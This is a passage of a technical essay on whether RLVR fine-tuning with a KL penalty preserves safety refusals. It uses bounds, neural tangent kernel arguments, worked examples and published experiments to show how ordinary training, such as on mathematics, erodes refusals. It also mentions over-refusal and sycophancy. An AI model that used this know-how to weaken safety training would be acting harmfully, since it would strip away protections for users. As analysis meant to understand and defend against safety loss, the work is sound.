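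For prompts in D, that step is valid because, by the family premise, one set of weights is optimal on all of them at once. For other prompts, the premise guarantees only that some optimal set of weights keeps the refusals. Training may not find that set, because behavior on prompts outside D doesn't affect the score. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) restricts its consistency theorem to training prompts. Under the theorem's assumptions, every solution equals π* for almost every such prompt. The invariance result of Cho and colleagues needs the same restriction, which would exclude the harmful prompts the result is meant to cover.

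The proof also leaves out gradients. It compares the model at the start of training with an ideal optimum and doesn't cover the training steps between them. Cho and colleagues used early stopping in their own training, so their models may not have reached the optimum even on the training prompts.

### When the worst-case bound is empty

For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a bound that needs only the first assumption. Let k(r) be the ratio p*(r|x)/p_ref(r|x). The change in safety is the reference average of (k − 1)·s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product, and s is never above 1, so

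$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(k-1)^2\big].$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper calls the resulting drift "explicitly bounded". How large is the bound?

Take a reward of 0 or 1 and count each complete response as a path. Let p be the reference model's success rate on the prompt. As β goes to zero, Dymetman shows, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which means that it drops the failures and rescales the successes to sum to 1. Each success becomes 1/p times as likely, so k is 1/p on successes and 0 on failures. Then

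$$\chi^2 = p\Big(\frac1p-1\Big)^2 + (1-p) = \frac1p - 1,$$

and the bound is √(1/p − 1). Average safety lies between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than 1 under any circumstances. At p = 0.5 the bound is exactly 1, and below that it is larger. For any prompt that the reference model gets right half the time or less, the bound tells us nothing.

For the mathematics problem with a 20% success rate, the bound is 2. Raising β lowers it slowly, to 1.12 at β = 0.5 and 0.51 at β = 1. At β = 1, however, the optimal accuracy is only about 40%, so the developer has given up most of the improvement. Cho and colleagues trained with β at 0.001 and 0.0001, where the small-β formula is practically exact.

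Part of this weakness comes from a loose step in the proof. The average of k − 1 is zero, so we can subtract the average of s from s before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. That replaces the factor of 1 with the standard deviation of s, which is at most 0.5, or at most 0.14 if the reference model is safe 98% of the time.

| Success rate p | Published bound | Tightened, any starting safety | Tightened, 98% safe at the start |
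|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 5.0 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The tightened bound is informative at success rates where the published one isn't, but it still can't help on the prompts that matter most. When a task asks for malicious code, only a compliant response can pass the tests, so p can't exceed the compliance rate. The more reliably the reference model refuses, the smaller p becomes and the weaker the bound. With 2% compliance, the published bound is at least 7. If every compliant response passes, the tightened bound is 0.98, which is the true change, because at small β the optimal policy stops refusing altogether.

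The bound can get worse if training can only choose between paths with intermediate success rates. Chen and colleagues show that as β goes to zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the most successful path. The bound is then √(1/q − 1), where q is how often the reference model took that path. If the reference model took that path one time in ten, the bound is 3, however high the model's overall success rate was.

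### What the result is good for

Within its limits, the covariance formula answers a useful question, namely whether the reward itself pushes against safety. Cho and colleagues contrast RLVR with training on learned human preferences, where a reward model can favor unsafe responses in ways that are hard to separate from its other preferences. A checker for algebra answers gives no such push on algebra problems. That removes one known cause of safety loss, and it's a fair point in favor of RLVR. (The proof doesn't use the fact that a program checks the answers, however. Any reward with the same covariance would do as well.)

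Shapira and colleagues applied the formula to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Agreement increases at the optimum exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward under the starting model. They found that reward gaps favoring agreement were common, and that these gaps shifted behavior in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that keeps sycophancy from rising. For verifiable rewards, they regard such a bias as a mistake in the checker's specification.

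A developer could run a similar check before any training. They would sample responses to the training prompts from the reference model, grade them for both success and safety, and compare the safety of the successful responses with the safety of all of them. For a 0-or-1 reward and small β, the difference on each prompt is the change in safety at the response-level optimum. This check would expose the malicious-code task if a few of the sampled responses complied. It wouldn't detect a loss of refusals caused by training on algebra, because no reward on any prompt favors that loss.

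Cho and colleagues also report experiments in which average harmfulness on harmful prompts rose after SFT but not after RLVR. The test prompts were outside the training set, where the theorem doesn't apply, so these results are separate evidence, although Cho and colleagues read them as confirming the theory.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the theorems. The closest empirical challenge is *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which audits reasoning models made by SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation. It finds that turning a model into a reasoning model does not preserve its behavior by default. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyzes the weights directly and derives conditions under which fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as mathematics tutoring, erodes safety even when the first updates avoid the directions in weight space that safety depends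 on.

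## How training on one prompt changes another

A neural network computes every response from the same weights, so an update that makes a correct proof more likely in response to one prompt can also make a refusal more or less likely in response to another. A short gradient calculation gives the size of this side effect.

### The effect of a single update

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of response y rises as that weight increases. A policy-gradient method samples a response y to a training prompt x, works out its advantage A(x, y), and moves the weights θ along this gradient:

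$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x).$$

The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. Now take a harmful prompt x′ that is absent from training, and some response y′ to it, such as one that complies. For a small step, the change in its log-probability is the gradient for y′ multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\;A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y'|x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y|x).$$

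*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for RLVR, with an error that shrinks as η². The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. As a function of the two prompt-response pairs, this inner product is called the neural tangent kernel. It is positive when changes to the weights that raise one log-probability tend to raise the other, and negative when they tend to lower it.

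In a table with a separate row for each prompt, a prompt's gradient has nonzero entries only in its own row. Every product in the sum for a mathematics prompt and a harmful prompt is therefore zero, and training on the first doesn't change the model's responses to the second. Nguyen and colleagues describe a kernel with no influence between examples as an ideal that language models rarely meet. That ideal would make little sense as a goal for a developer, because a model with that kernel would learn nothing from one mathematics problem about the next. Capability training is useful because the kernel between different prompts isn't zero.

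The KL penalty enters the formula only through the advantage. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) subtracts the penalty from the reward of the sampled response, so a large divergence on the training prompt can shrink or reverse the step. But the formula does not include the reference model's probabilities on the harmful prompt, and β has no direct effect on the kernel.

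For a whole run, *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact version. If δ is the total change in the weights from their starting values θ₀, then

$$\log\pi_{\theta}(y'|x') - \log\pi_{\theta_0}(y'|x') = \int_0^1 \delta\cdot\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0+s\delta}(y'|x')\,ds.$$

The integral averages the gradient for y′ along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The probability of y′ stays the same only if the total weight change has a zero inner product with that average gradient.

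The one-step formula uses the gradients at a single point, and they change as the weights move. How much this matters depends on the run. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel when an explicit penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. (That penalty measures distance between weights, so it isn't a KL penalty.)

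### Two prompts that share weights

The smallest useful example has one training prompt, one harmful prompt and two possible responses, answering and declining. Each prompt is described by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ, which has Euclidean length 1. The logit, or log-odds of answering, is the inner product of the policy's weights with φ. The training prompt starts at logit 0, so the policy answers it half the time. The harmful prompt starts at −4, so the policy answers it 1.8% of the time. The two feature vectors have an inner product, or overlap, of 0.5. Answering the training prompt gives a reward of 1 and declining it gives 0. The harmful prompt never appears in training.

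When the policy answers a prompt with probability p, the gradient of the log-probability of answering is (1 − p)φ. This is 0.5φ for the training prompt and 0.982φ′ for the harmful one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.5 × 0.982 × 0.5, or about 0.245. If the sampled answer has an advantage of +1 and the step size is 0.1, a single update raises the log-probability of complying with the harmful prompt by about 0.025, which increases compliance from 1.80% to 1.84%. Sampling a refusal of the training prompt, with an advantage of −1, has the same effect because both the advantage and the gradient change sign.

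For the full run, let z be the training prompt's logit, which starts at 0. The slope of the objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(1-\beta z),$$

and it reaches zero at z = 1/β. This is the closed-form optimum again, with the odds of answering multiplied by exp(1/β). Every update adds some multiple of φ to the weights, so by the end they have moved by φ/β. The harmful prompt's logit has then risen by φ′·φ/β, or 0.5/β.

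| | Start | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt: logit | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Training prompt: answered | 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| Harmful prompt: logit | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| Harmful prompt: compliance | 1.8% | 4.7% | 73% |
| KL divergence, training prompt | 0 | 0.33 nats | 0.69 nats |
| KL divergence, harmful prompt | 0 | 0.02 nats | 2.36 nats |

Both runs reach the exact maximum of the objective, 0.717 at β = 0.5 and 0.931 at β = 0.1. The grader makes no mistakes, the gradient of the penalty is correct, and training doesn't stop early. Even so, at β = 0.1 the policy complies with the harmful request nearly three times in four.

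Cho and colleagues' proof assumes that some setting of the weights produces the ideal policy, and that is true here too. Some weights put the training prompt at logit 10 and leave the harmful prompt at −4. These weights are about 11.5 from the starting point, but gradient ascent stops at a solution with the same maximum score that is only 10 away.

In this example, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts harmful compliance from 73% to 4.7%, but it also lowers the rate at which the model answers the training prompt to 88%. The protection is a side effect of limiting how much the model changes on the training prompt, and how much protection a given β provides depends on an overlap between prompts that the developer hasn't measured.

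The closed-form optimum would give the same rise of 0.5/β if the harmful prompt were in training and complying earned 0.5 more than refusing. In effect, the shared weights turn a reward of 1 on one prompt into a reward of 0.5 on the other. An overlap of 0.1 would therefore act like the earlier stray format bonus of 0.1, and a smaller β would magnify it in the same way.

This can happen before training reaches the optimum. Suppose β is low enough to allow high accuracy. If training stops when the policy answers the training prompt 99% of the time, harmful compliance is 15%. If it stops at 99.9%, harmful compliance is 37%. Harmful compliance more than doubles over a gain of 0.9 percentage points on the training prompt because the logit is still rising when the training probability is close to its ceiling.

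Real training differs from this example in many ways. It has thousands of training prompts, whose effects on a harmful prompt may add up or cancel. It usually uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step and so changes how much that weight counts in the inner product. The features also change during training.

### What decides the direction and size

With an overlap of −0.5 instead of 0.5, the same training would strengthen refusal. Harmful compliance would fall to 0.7% at β = 0.5 and to about 0.01% at β = 0.1. The direction of the change also depends on which response earns the reward. If the training problem lacks necessary information and the grader rewards the model for declining to solve it, a positive overlap makes the model refuse the harmful prompt more often.

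Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use handwritten digits to illustrate the role of similarity. After an update on an image of a 4, the network gives the label "4" a higher probability on other images of a 4, and also on images of a 9 that resemble a 4, where the label is wrong. Its predictions barely change on images that look quite different. They suggest that a similar effect explains one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from its training answer to another. A harmful request worded like a textbook exercise could, like the 9, be similar enough to the training prompts for the habit of answering to carry over.

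"Similar" here means similar as measured by the network's kernel, which may not match a human reader's judgment. *TraPO* (2025) derives how a GRPO update on one question affects the answers to another, and assumes that the kernel is positive for correct answers to questions of similar meaning. That is plausible for two algebra problems, but it doesn't determine the kernel's sign for an algebra problem and a request for malware.

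In a language model, part of the transfer goes through individual tokens. The last layer turns a feature vector, computed from the prompt and the response so far, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that comes from this last layer and a part that comes from the layers before it. Suppose that training samples token v in context c. The last-layer part changes the token logits in another context c′ by

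$$\eta\,A\,\big(\phi(c)\cdot\phi(c')\big)\,\big(e_v - \pi(\cdot|c)\big),$$

where e_v is a list with a 1 for token v and a 0 for every other token. If the features overlap positively and the advantage is positive, token v gains more than any other token. Tomihari proves that this is true in every context, whatever the context is about. So if training rewards responses that open with "Sure", this part of the kernel also favors "Sure" as the first word after a harmful request. The part from the earlier layers can reinforce that push or oppose it.

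The rest of a response tends to follow from its opening words. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, which made them answer many harmful requests. They then started each response with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights further. This cut the share of unsafe responses from 60% to 2% in one model and from 86% to 35% in another.

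GRPO limits this channel in one way. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all 16 responses to a mathematics problem open with the same word, the pushes on that word cancel (ignoring any adjustment for response length). Only openings that are more common among successful responses gain probability. But a refusal of a training prompt almost never earns the reward. In a group with 4 correct responses and a single refusal, the refusal's opening gets an advantage of about −0.6, and no correct response shares that opening to offset it. Programming tasks about computer security, which a cautious model sometimes declines, could therefore weaken refusals more than algebra does, even when each task is legitimate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that GRPO's effective step size varies from token to token, so counting responses gives only a rough estimate of the push.

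Over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model declines harmless requests, is a sign that these overlaps exist. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyzes it with Ren and Sutherland's method, tracking the first token of the response. The inner product is the same in both directions, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states as a theorem about one-step updates. So if learning to refuse a harmful request makes a model more likely to refuse a harmless one, then learning to answer the harmless one, starting from the same weights, makes it less likely to refuse the harmful one.

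One well-documented case of such a transfer comes from mathematics. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems Nguyen and colleagues used, ordinary language had the higher success rate at the start, and RLVR moved the model toward it. The model then also abandoned code on Minerva, a separate set of test problems where code had initially done better. RLVR gave no reward for that change on Minerva, so it carried over from the training problems.

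### Transfer error

The term for this problem in reinforcement learning theory is transfer error. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies algorithms that repeatedly fit a function to the value of each action and then move the policy's weights in the direction of the fit. They fit the function on the situations that occur in training. The transfer error is the function's average squared error on a different set of situations, the ones that matter for comparing the policy with another. It is zero when the policy is a table of probabilities.

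In the two-prompt example, the fit has to assign a value of 1 to answering the training prompt and 0 to declining it. The shortest weight vector that does so is φ, which has zero error on the training prompt. On the harmful prompt, φ assigns complying a value of φ·φ′, or 0.5. If no response to the harmful prompt has any value, this estimate is 0.5 too high. Averaging the squared errors over the two responses with equal weight, as Agarwal and colleagues do, gives a transfer error of 0.125. The 0.5 error is the effective reward that increased harmful compliance in the worked example.

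For responses graded as a whole, the transfer error is at most the error on the training distribution multiplied by a distribution mismatch coefficient. This coefficient is the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in the comparison distribution and how often it occurs in training. If we care only about one harmful prompt and it makes up 1% of training, the coefficient is 100. If the prompt is absent from training, the coefficient is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the transfer error, however small the training error is.

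A second quantity, the relative condition number, compares how strongly a change of weights can affect the two sets of situations. It is also infinite in the example, because a weight change at right angles to φ has no effect on the training prompt but still affects the harmful one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that there is always a training distribution for which this number is at most the number of features. To keep it low, training has to cover the directions in feature space, which is far less than covering every possible prompt. Adding a sample of harmful prompts to training might therefore help.

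These theorems bound how far a policy's reward can fall short, so they don't directly bound the loss of refusals. Agarwal and colleagues also remark that modern machine learning often transfers much better than worst-case theory suggests. Better transfer helps a model solve new mathematics problems, but it may also weaken refusals, because a tendency to attempt whatever the user asks would transfer too.

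### How much overlap there is

Tomihari measured the overlap between the last-layer features of 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. It was positive for every pair, with minimums of 0.25 and 0.04 respectively. The 0.5 in the worked example is therefore not unusual for last-layer features. But these were general prompts, not pairs of mathematics problems and harmful requests, and the figures leave out the part of the kernel that comes from earlier layers.

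Gradients over all the weights look far less alike. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version, which is roughly the direction that undoes safety training. The cosine similarity over all weights was about 0.006. In one matrix in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 0.029, and among the 1,000 weights in that matrix that safety training had changed most, it was 0.119.

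A cosine similarity of 0.006 indicates some overlap. It is nearly 200 times the typical value of about 0.00003 for two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions. The change in behavior also depends on the lengths of the gradients and on how many updates point in a similar direction, which the cosine doesn't measure.

Harmful prompts may well drift together. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, and that the gradient of a single refusal example closely matches the gradient of a whole batch. If capability training overlaps with one refusal, it probably overlaps with many others in the same way. (The same property makes repair cheap, since one refusal example points in nearly the right direction for all of them.)

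Guo and colleagues used SFT to test whether low overlap protects a model in practice. They ranked examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of explicitly harmful training data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on the 100 examples that matched least and on 100 random ones, and repeated the test with a second ranking method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe response.

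| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | 100 lowest, gradient match | 100 lowest, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 added safety examples | 0% | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With about 10,000 added safety examples | 0% | 63% | 55% | 71% |

Choosing low-overlap examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded in all six. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients affect the severity of the damage but are not its main cause. The result is still compatible with the kernel formula, because the lowest overlap available in Alpaca needn't be zero or negative, and a ranking made before training may be out of date after the 25 updates in each run. The experiment shows that filtering examples by their initial gradients is a weak safeguard. It used SFT, which imitates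 fixed responses, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be under RLVR.

Overlap can also grow during training. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much each update in their RLVR runs changed the probability of responses outside the current batch. The changes became larger over time, and correct solutions that the original model used to produce became less likely. Violations of the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch but kept growing on a separate set of responses that the original model had written, so clipping didn't contain the changes. The runs used only mathematics problems and had no KL penalty, so they show interference between prompts but don't test whether a penalty would have reduced it.

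*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* measures overlap after fine-tuning, using the actual weight change δ. It computes δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix built from the gradients of 100 safe responses. F is the average outer product of each gradient with itself, so δᵀFδ is the average of (δ·∇log π)², the squared first-order change in the log-probability of those responses. Squaring removes the sign, so the score measures how much safety behavior changed, but not in which direction.

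With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was low for harmless data, including 100 grade-school mathematics problems. It was much higher for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, similar to the score for openly harmful data. It didn't single out 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data, and it didn't track harmfulness with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Harmfulness rose after fine-tuning on every dataset, including mathematics, so low overlap didn't rule out damage. One proposed reason is that the curvature of the training loss bends the path of the weights toward directions that the first updates avoided.

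## Whether small divergence on training prompts limits divergence elsewhere

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can weaken refusals, but the KL penalty might also limit divergence on prompts where it is not computed. The penalty favors weight changes that barely alter the policy on the training prompts. Such changes may also barely alter it on harmful prompts, but theory does not guarantee this. In experiments, divergence on the training prompts often does predict how much a model forgets, but most of these experiments measured general skills, not refusals.

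### One weight change, two divergences

Let δ be the change in the weights since the start of training, and let S be any set of prompts. The average divergence on S is zero when δ is zero and is never negative, so its expansion has no linear term. For small δ,

$$D_S(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_S\,\delta, \qquad F_S = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)^\top\big].$$

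F_S is the Fisher information for that set of prompts. It acts as a curvature, measuring how fast the divergence grows in each direction of weight space. The approximation is the same for either order of the arguments in the KL divergence.

The training prompts T and the harmful prompts H have different matrices, so one weight change can cost little on the first set and a lot on the second. The ratio of the two divergences is

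$$\frac{D_H(\delta)}{D_T(\delta)} \approx \frac{\delta^\top F_H\,\delta}{\delta^\top F_T\,\delta}.$$

Its largest possible value is the largest generalized eigenvalue λ, where F_H v = λF_T v for some direction v.

A known λ would give a developer a useful guarantee, at least for small changes. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the refusal rate to √(D_H/2). If the training divergence is 0.001 nats, that limit is 2.2 percentage points for λ = 1 and 22 percentage points for λ = 100.

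Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a token-by-token version of this limit. The average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where B is the range of the reward, H here is the maximum response length in tokens, and D̄ is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. If refusing earns 1, responses run to 500 tokens and D̄ is 0.0001 nats, the refusal rate can move by up to 16 points. Luo and colleagues stress that D̄ has to come from the old task. Divergence on the new task can stand in for it only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

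For dissimilar prompts, λ has no upper limit. Like the relative condition number in the two-prompt example, it is infinite if moving the parameters in some direction changes the response to a harmful prompt but doesn't change the response to any training prompt. Real networks have such directions. For example, many language models store a separate list of numbers for each input token. If a token appears in requests about nerve agents but never in the mathematics data, changing its numbers may greatly change the responses to those requests without affecting the response to any training prompt.

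Exact gradient ascent won't move the weights along such a direction, because the training objective has no slope along it. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still can. The more likely problem is a direction that changes the model's outputs slightly on the training prompts and a lot on the harmful prompts. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that a small update with divergence at most K can move the weights a distance of at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest curvature among the directions the update uses. The harmful-prompt divergence is then at most K times the largest curvature in F_H, divided by μ. This bound goes to infinity as μ approaches zero.

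The quadratic approximation also becomes inaccurate once the weights have moved far. In the earlier example with one training prompt and one harmful prompt, the harmful-prompt divergence starts at 1.8% of the training-prompt divergence, but at the optimum for β = 0.1 it is 3.4 times the training-prompt divergence. A developer who extrapolated from the initial ratio would greatly underestimate the divergence on the harmful prompt.

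If the developer lowers β further, to 0.05, harmful compliance rises from 73% to 99.8%, and the divergence on the harmful prompt rises from 2.36 to about 4.0 nats. The divergence on the training prompt rises by only 0.0005 nats, because the policy already answers that prompt correctly almost every time. The policy started at 50%, so its divergence there can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Verifiable tasks generally have a similar ceiling. At the closed-form optimum, a prompt that the reference model solves with probability p contributes at most ln(1/p) nats to the divergence, however small β is.

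### Random directions and curved paths

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues at Princeton make precise an optimistic argument that needs no bound on λ, and explain why they think it fails. The argument is that a model has billions of weights and refusals seem to depend on a few directions in weight space, so an update for an unrelated task should mostly miss those directions.

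They score a skill such as refusing by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses, and they assume that the safety-trained model already matches the ideal distribution exactly. The loss of the skill then equals the KL divergence from the safety-trained model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over safety prompts. This divergence is D_H, which training doesn't measure.

For a step of length η in a random direction among n weights, the expected loss is

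$$\mathbb{E}[D_H] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F_H),$$

where the trace Tr(F_H) adds up the curvatures in all directions. Suppose there are a billion weights and ten directions share all the curvature equally. A random step then does a hundred-millionth of the harm of an equally long step along one of the ten.

Training updates aren't random, though. The earlier cosine similarity of 0.006 with the direction that undoes safety training is nearly 200 times the random value. Divergence scales with the square of this similarity, so movement in that direction causes about 36,000 times as much divergence as it would for a random update of the same size.

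Springer and colleagues are more interested in updates that start out with almost no overlap. They describe training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after time t are

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The first term describes movement in a straight line, and the second describes the bend that appears because the gradient changes as the weights move. The "alignment instability condition" has three parts. Nearly all of the safety curvature must lie in a few directions, the initial gradient g must have almost no component along those directions, and the bend (∇g)g must have a component along them whose size, weighted by the safety curvature, is at least γ.

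Under these conditions, the weights drift into the sensitive directions by about γt²/2. The loss is half the square of the drift, or γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. (The refusal rate itself would change more slowly. For small changes it varies as the square root of the divergence, so doubling the time would roughly quadruple the drop.)

The published proof has a gap. It derives a loss of order t⁴ and then subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger when t is small. At t = 0.1, ignoring constants, the loss is 0.0001 and the error term is 0.001, so the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out.

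The fourth power is still a plausible rate. If the first gradient has exactly no effect on the safety responses, their probabilities change only in proportion to t², and the divergence is quadratic in those changes, so it would scale as t⁴. But the t² change comes from both the bend in the path and the curvature of the probabilities along the original direction. The theorem includes only the bend, and the two effects could cancel.

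The experiments all compare finished models rather than tracking harmfulness during training, so none of them tests the fourth power. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models with SFT on seven datasets, gave them 520 harmful requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
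|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 grade-school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to resemble harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
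| Openly harmful data | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The mathematics row is the closest to capability training. Full fine-tuning on the same 100 problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 and Llama's from 1.11 to 1.38. Qwen's learning rate was twice Llama's, which may account for part of the gap. With LoRA, training on the mathematics problems or the dialogue summaries didn't raise Llama's score. That contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, though the theorem makes damage unavoidable only where its three conditions hold.

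### How far this carries over to reinforcement learning

All of those runs used SFT. The mathematics of the bend isn't specific to SFT, however, because it needs only a smooth objective and small steps along its gradient. Write R for the average reward on the training prompts. At the reference model the KL penalty has zero gradient, and its second derivative is βF_T. Gradient flow on the penalized objective therefore gives

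$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 = t\,\nabla R + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\big(\nabla^2 R - \beta F_T\big)\nabla R + O(t^3).$$

The penalty does not affect the initial direction of training. It first affects how the training path bends, in a way that depends on the curvature of the KL divergence on the training prompts. This may push the path toward or away from the directions that refusals depend on.

This formula does not determine the size of the bend, and there are reasons to expect the size to differ between SFT and on-policy reinforcement learning. SFT trains the model toward fixed responses, which may have had low probability under the model. On-policy reinforcement learning trains on responses sampled from the current policy, so it can only reweight what the model already produces. Real runs also differ from gradient flow because they use noisy gradients, clipping and the Adam optimizer.

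Zhu and colleagues found that, in a set of published models, SFT typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights exactly as they were, while RLVR left between 36% and 92% unchanged. Most of that difference comes from rounding, because the usual 16-bit number format can't store very small changes. When the researchers raised the learning rate, few weights stayed unchanged.

A second difference seems more robust. RLVR tends to avoid a model's "principal weights", the largest weights in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix, while SFT tends to change them. Zhu and colleagues use these weights as a stand-in for high-curvature directions, which take too much compute to find in large models. Five RLVR runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, also changed many of the same weights. The researchers then scrambled the internal coordinates of two layers without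 altering what the network computes. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others, so the pattern comes from the starting model's structure.

If refusals depend on principal weights, RLVR should damage them less than SFT does. But the weights can move far in a low-curvature direction before the divergence on training prompts becomes noticeable. In that case μ is small, and the bound on harmful-prompt divergence is weakest. Determining the effect on refusals would require measuring the curvature on harmful prompts along the directions RLVR takes, which the principal-weight comparisons don't do.

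### Curvature that changes during training

A developer could in principle estimate F_H before training and check planned updates against it. But Guo and colleagues found that such an estimate can quickly become outdated. In their SFT runs, even low-overlap examples broke refusals.

They estimated the Fisher information for safety from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and for general knowledge from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The curvature was more concentrated for safety: among the 64 sharpest directions in each part of the network, the sharpest one accounted for 49% of the curvature for safety and 27% for science. Safety training then lowered the peak safety curvature by a factor of about 100 across most layers, so the finished model looked flat and stable. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the peak in the last layer's output matrix had risen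 11.2-fold for safety, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

Guo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of routing, in which the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. When they decoded the model's intermediate states into words, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe responses back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model had lost its representation of harmfulness.

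Copying the last layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. A large effect is expected there, since almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion into token probabilities. The effect grew with the depth of the copied layer, which is more informative because it means that the changes in later layers were still undoing refusals when an earlier layer's state came from the safety-trained model.

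The sharpening may be partly an effect of weakening refusals rather than a cause. In the two-response example, the gradient for a refusal is proportional to the probability p of complying, so curvature estimated from refusals is proportional to p². It rises about 770-fold as compliance goes from 1.8% to 50%. Measured curvature will therefore rise as refusals become less confident, whatever the mechanism. This doesn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last ones sharpened. Either way, curvature measured on a model that refuses reliably will understate how fast the divergence grows once refusals start to fail.

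### The evidence that divergence predicts forgetting

In theory, divergence can be large on harmful prompts while it is small on training prompts, but this may be uncommon. The best evidence that the two are closely linked comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets when it learns something new.

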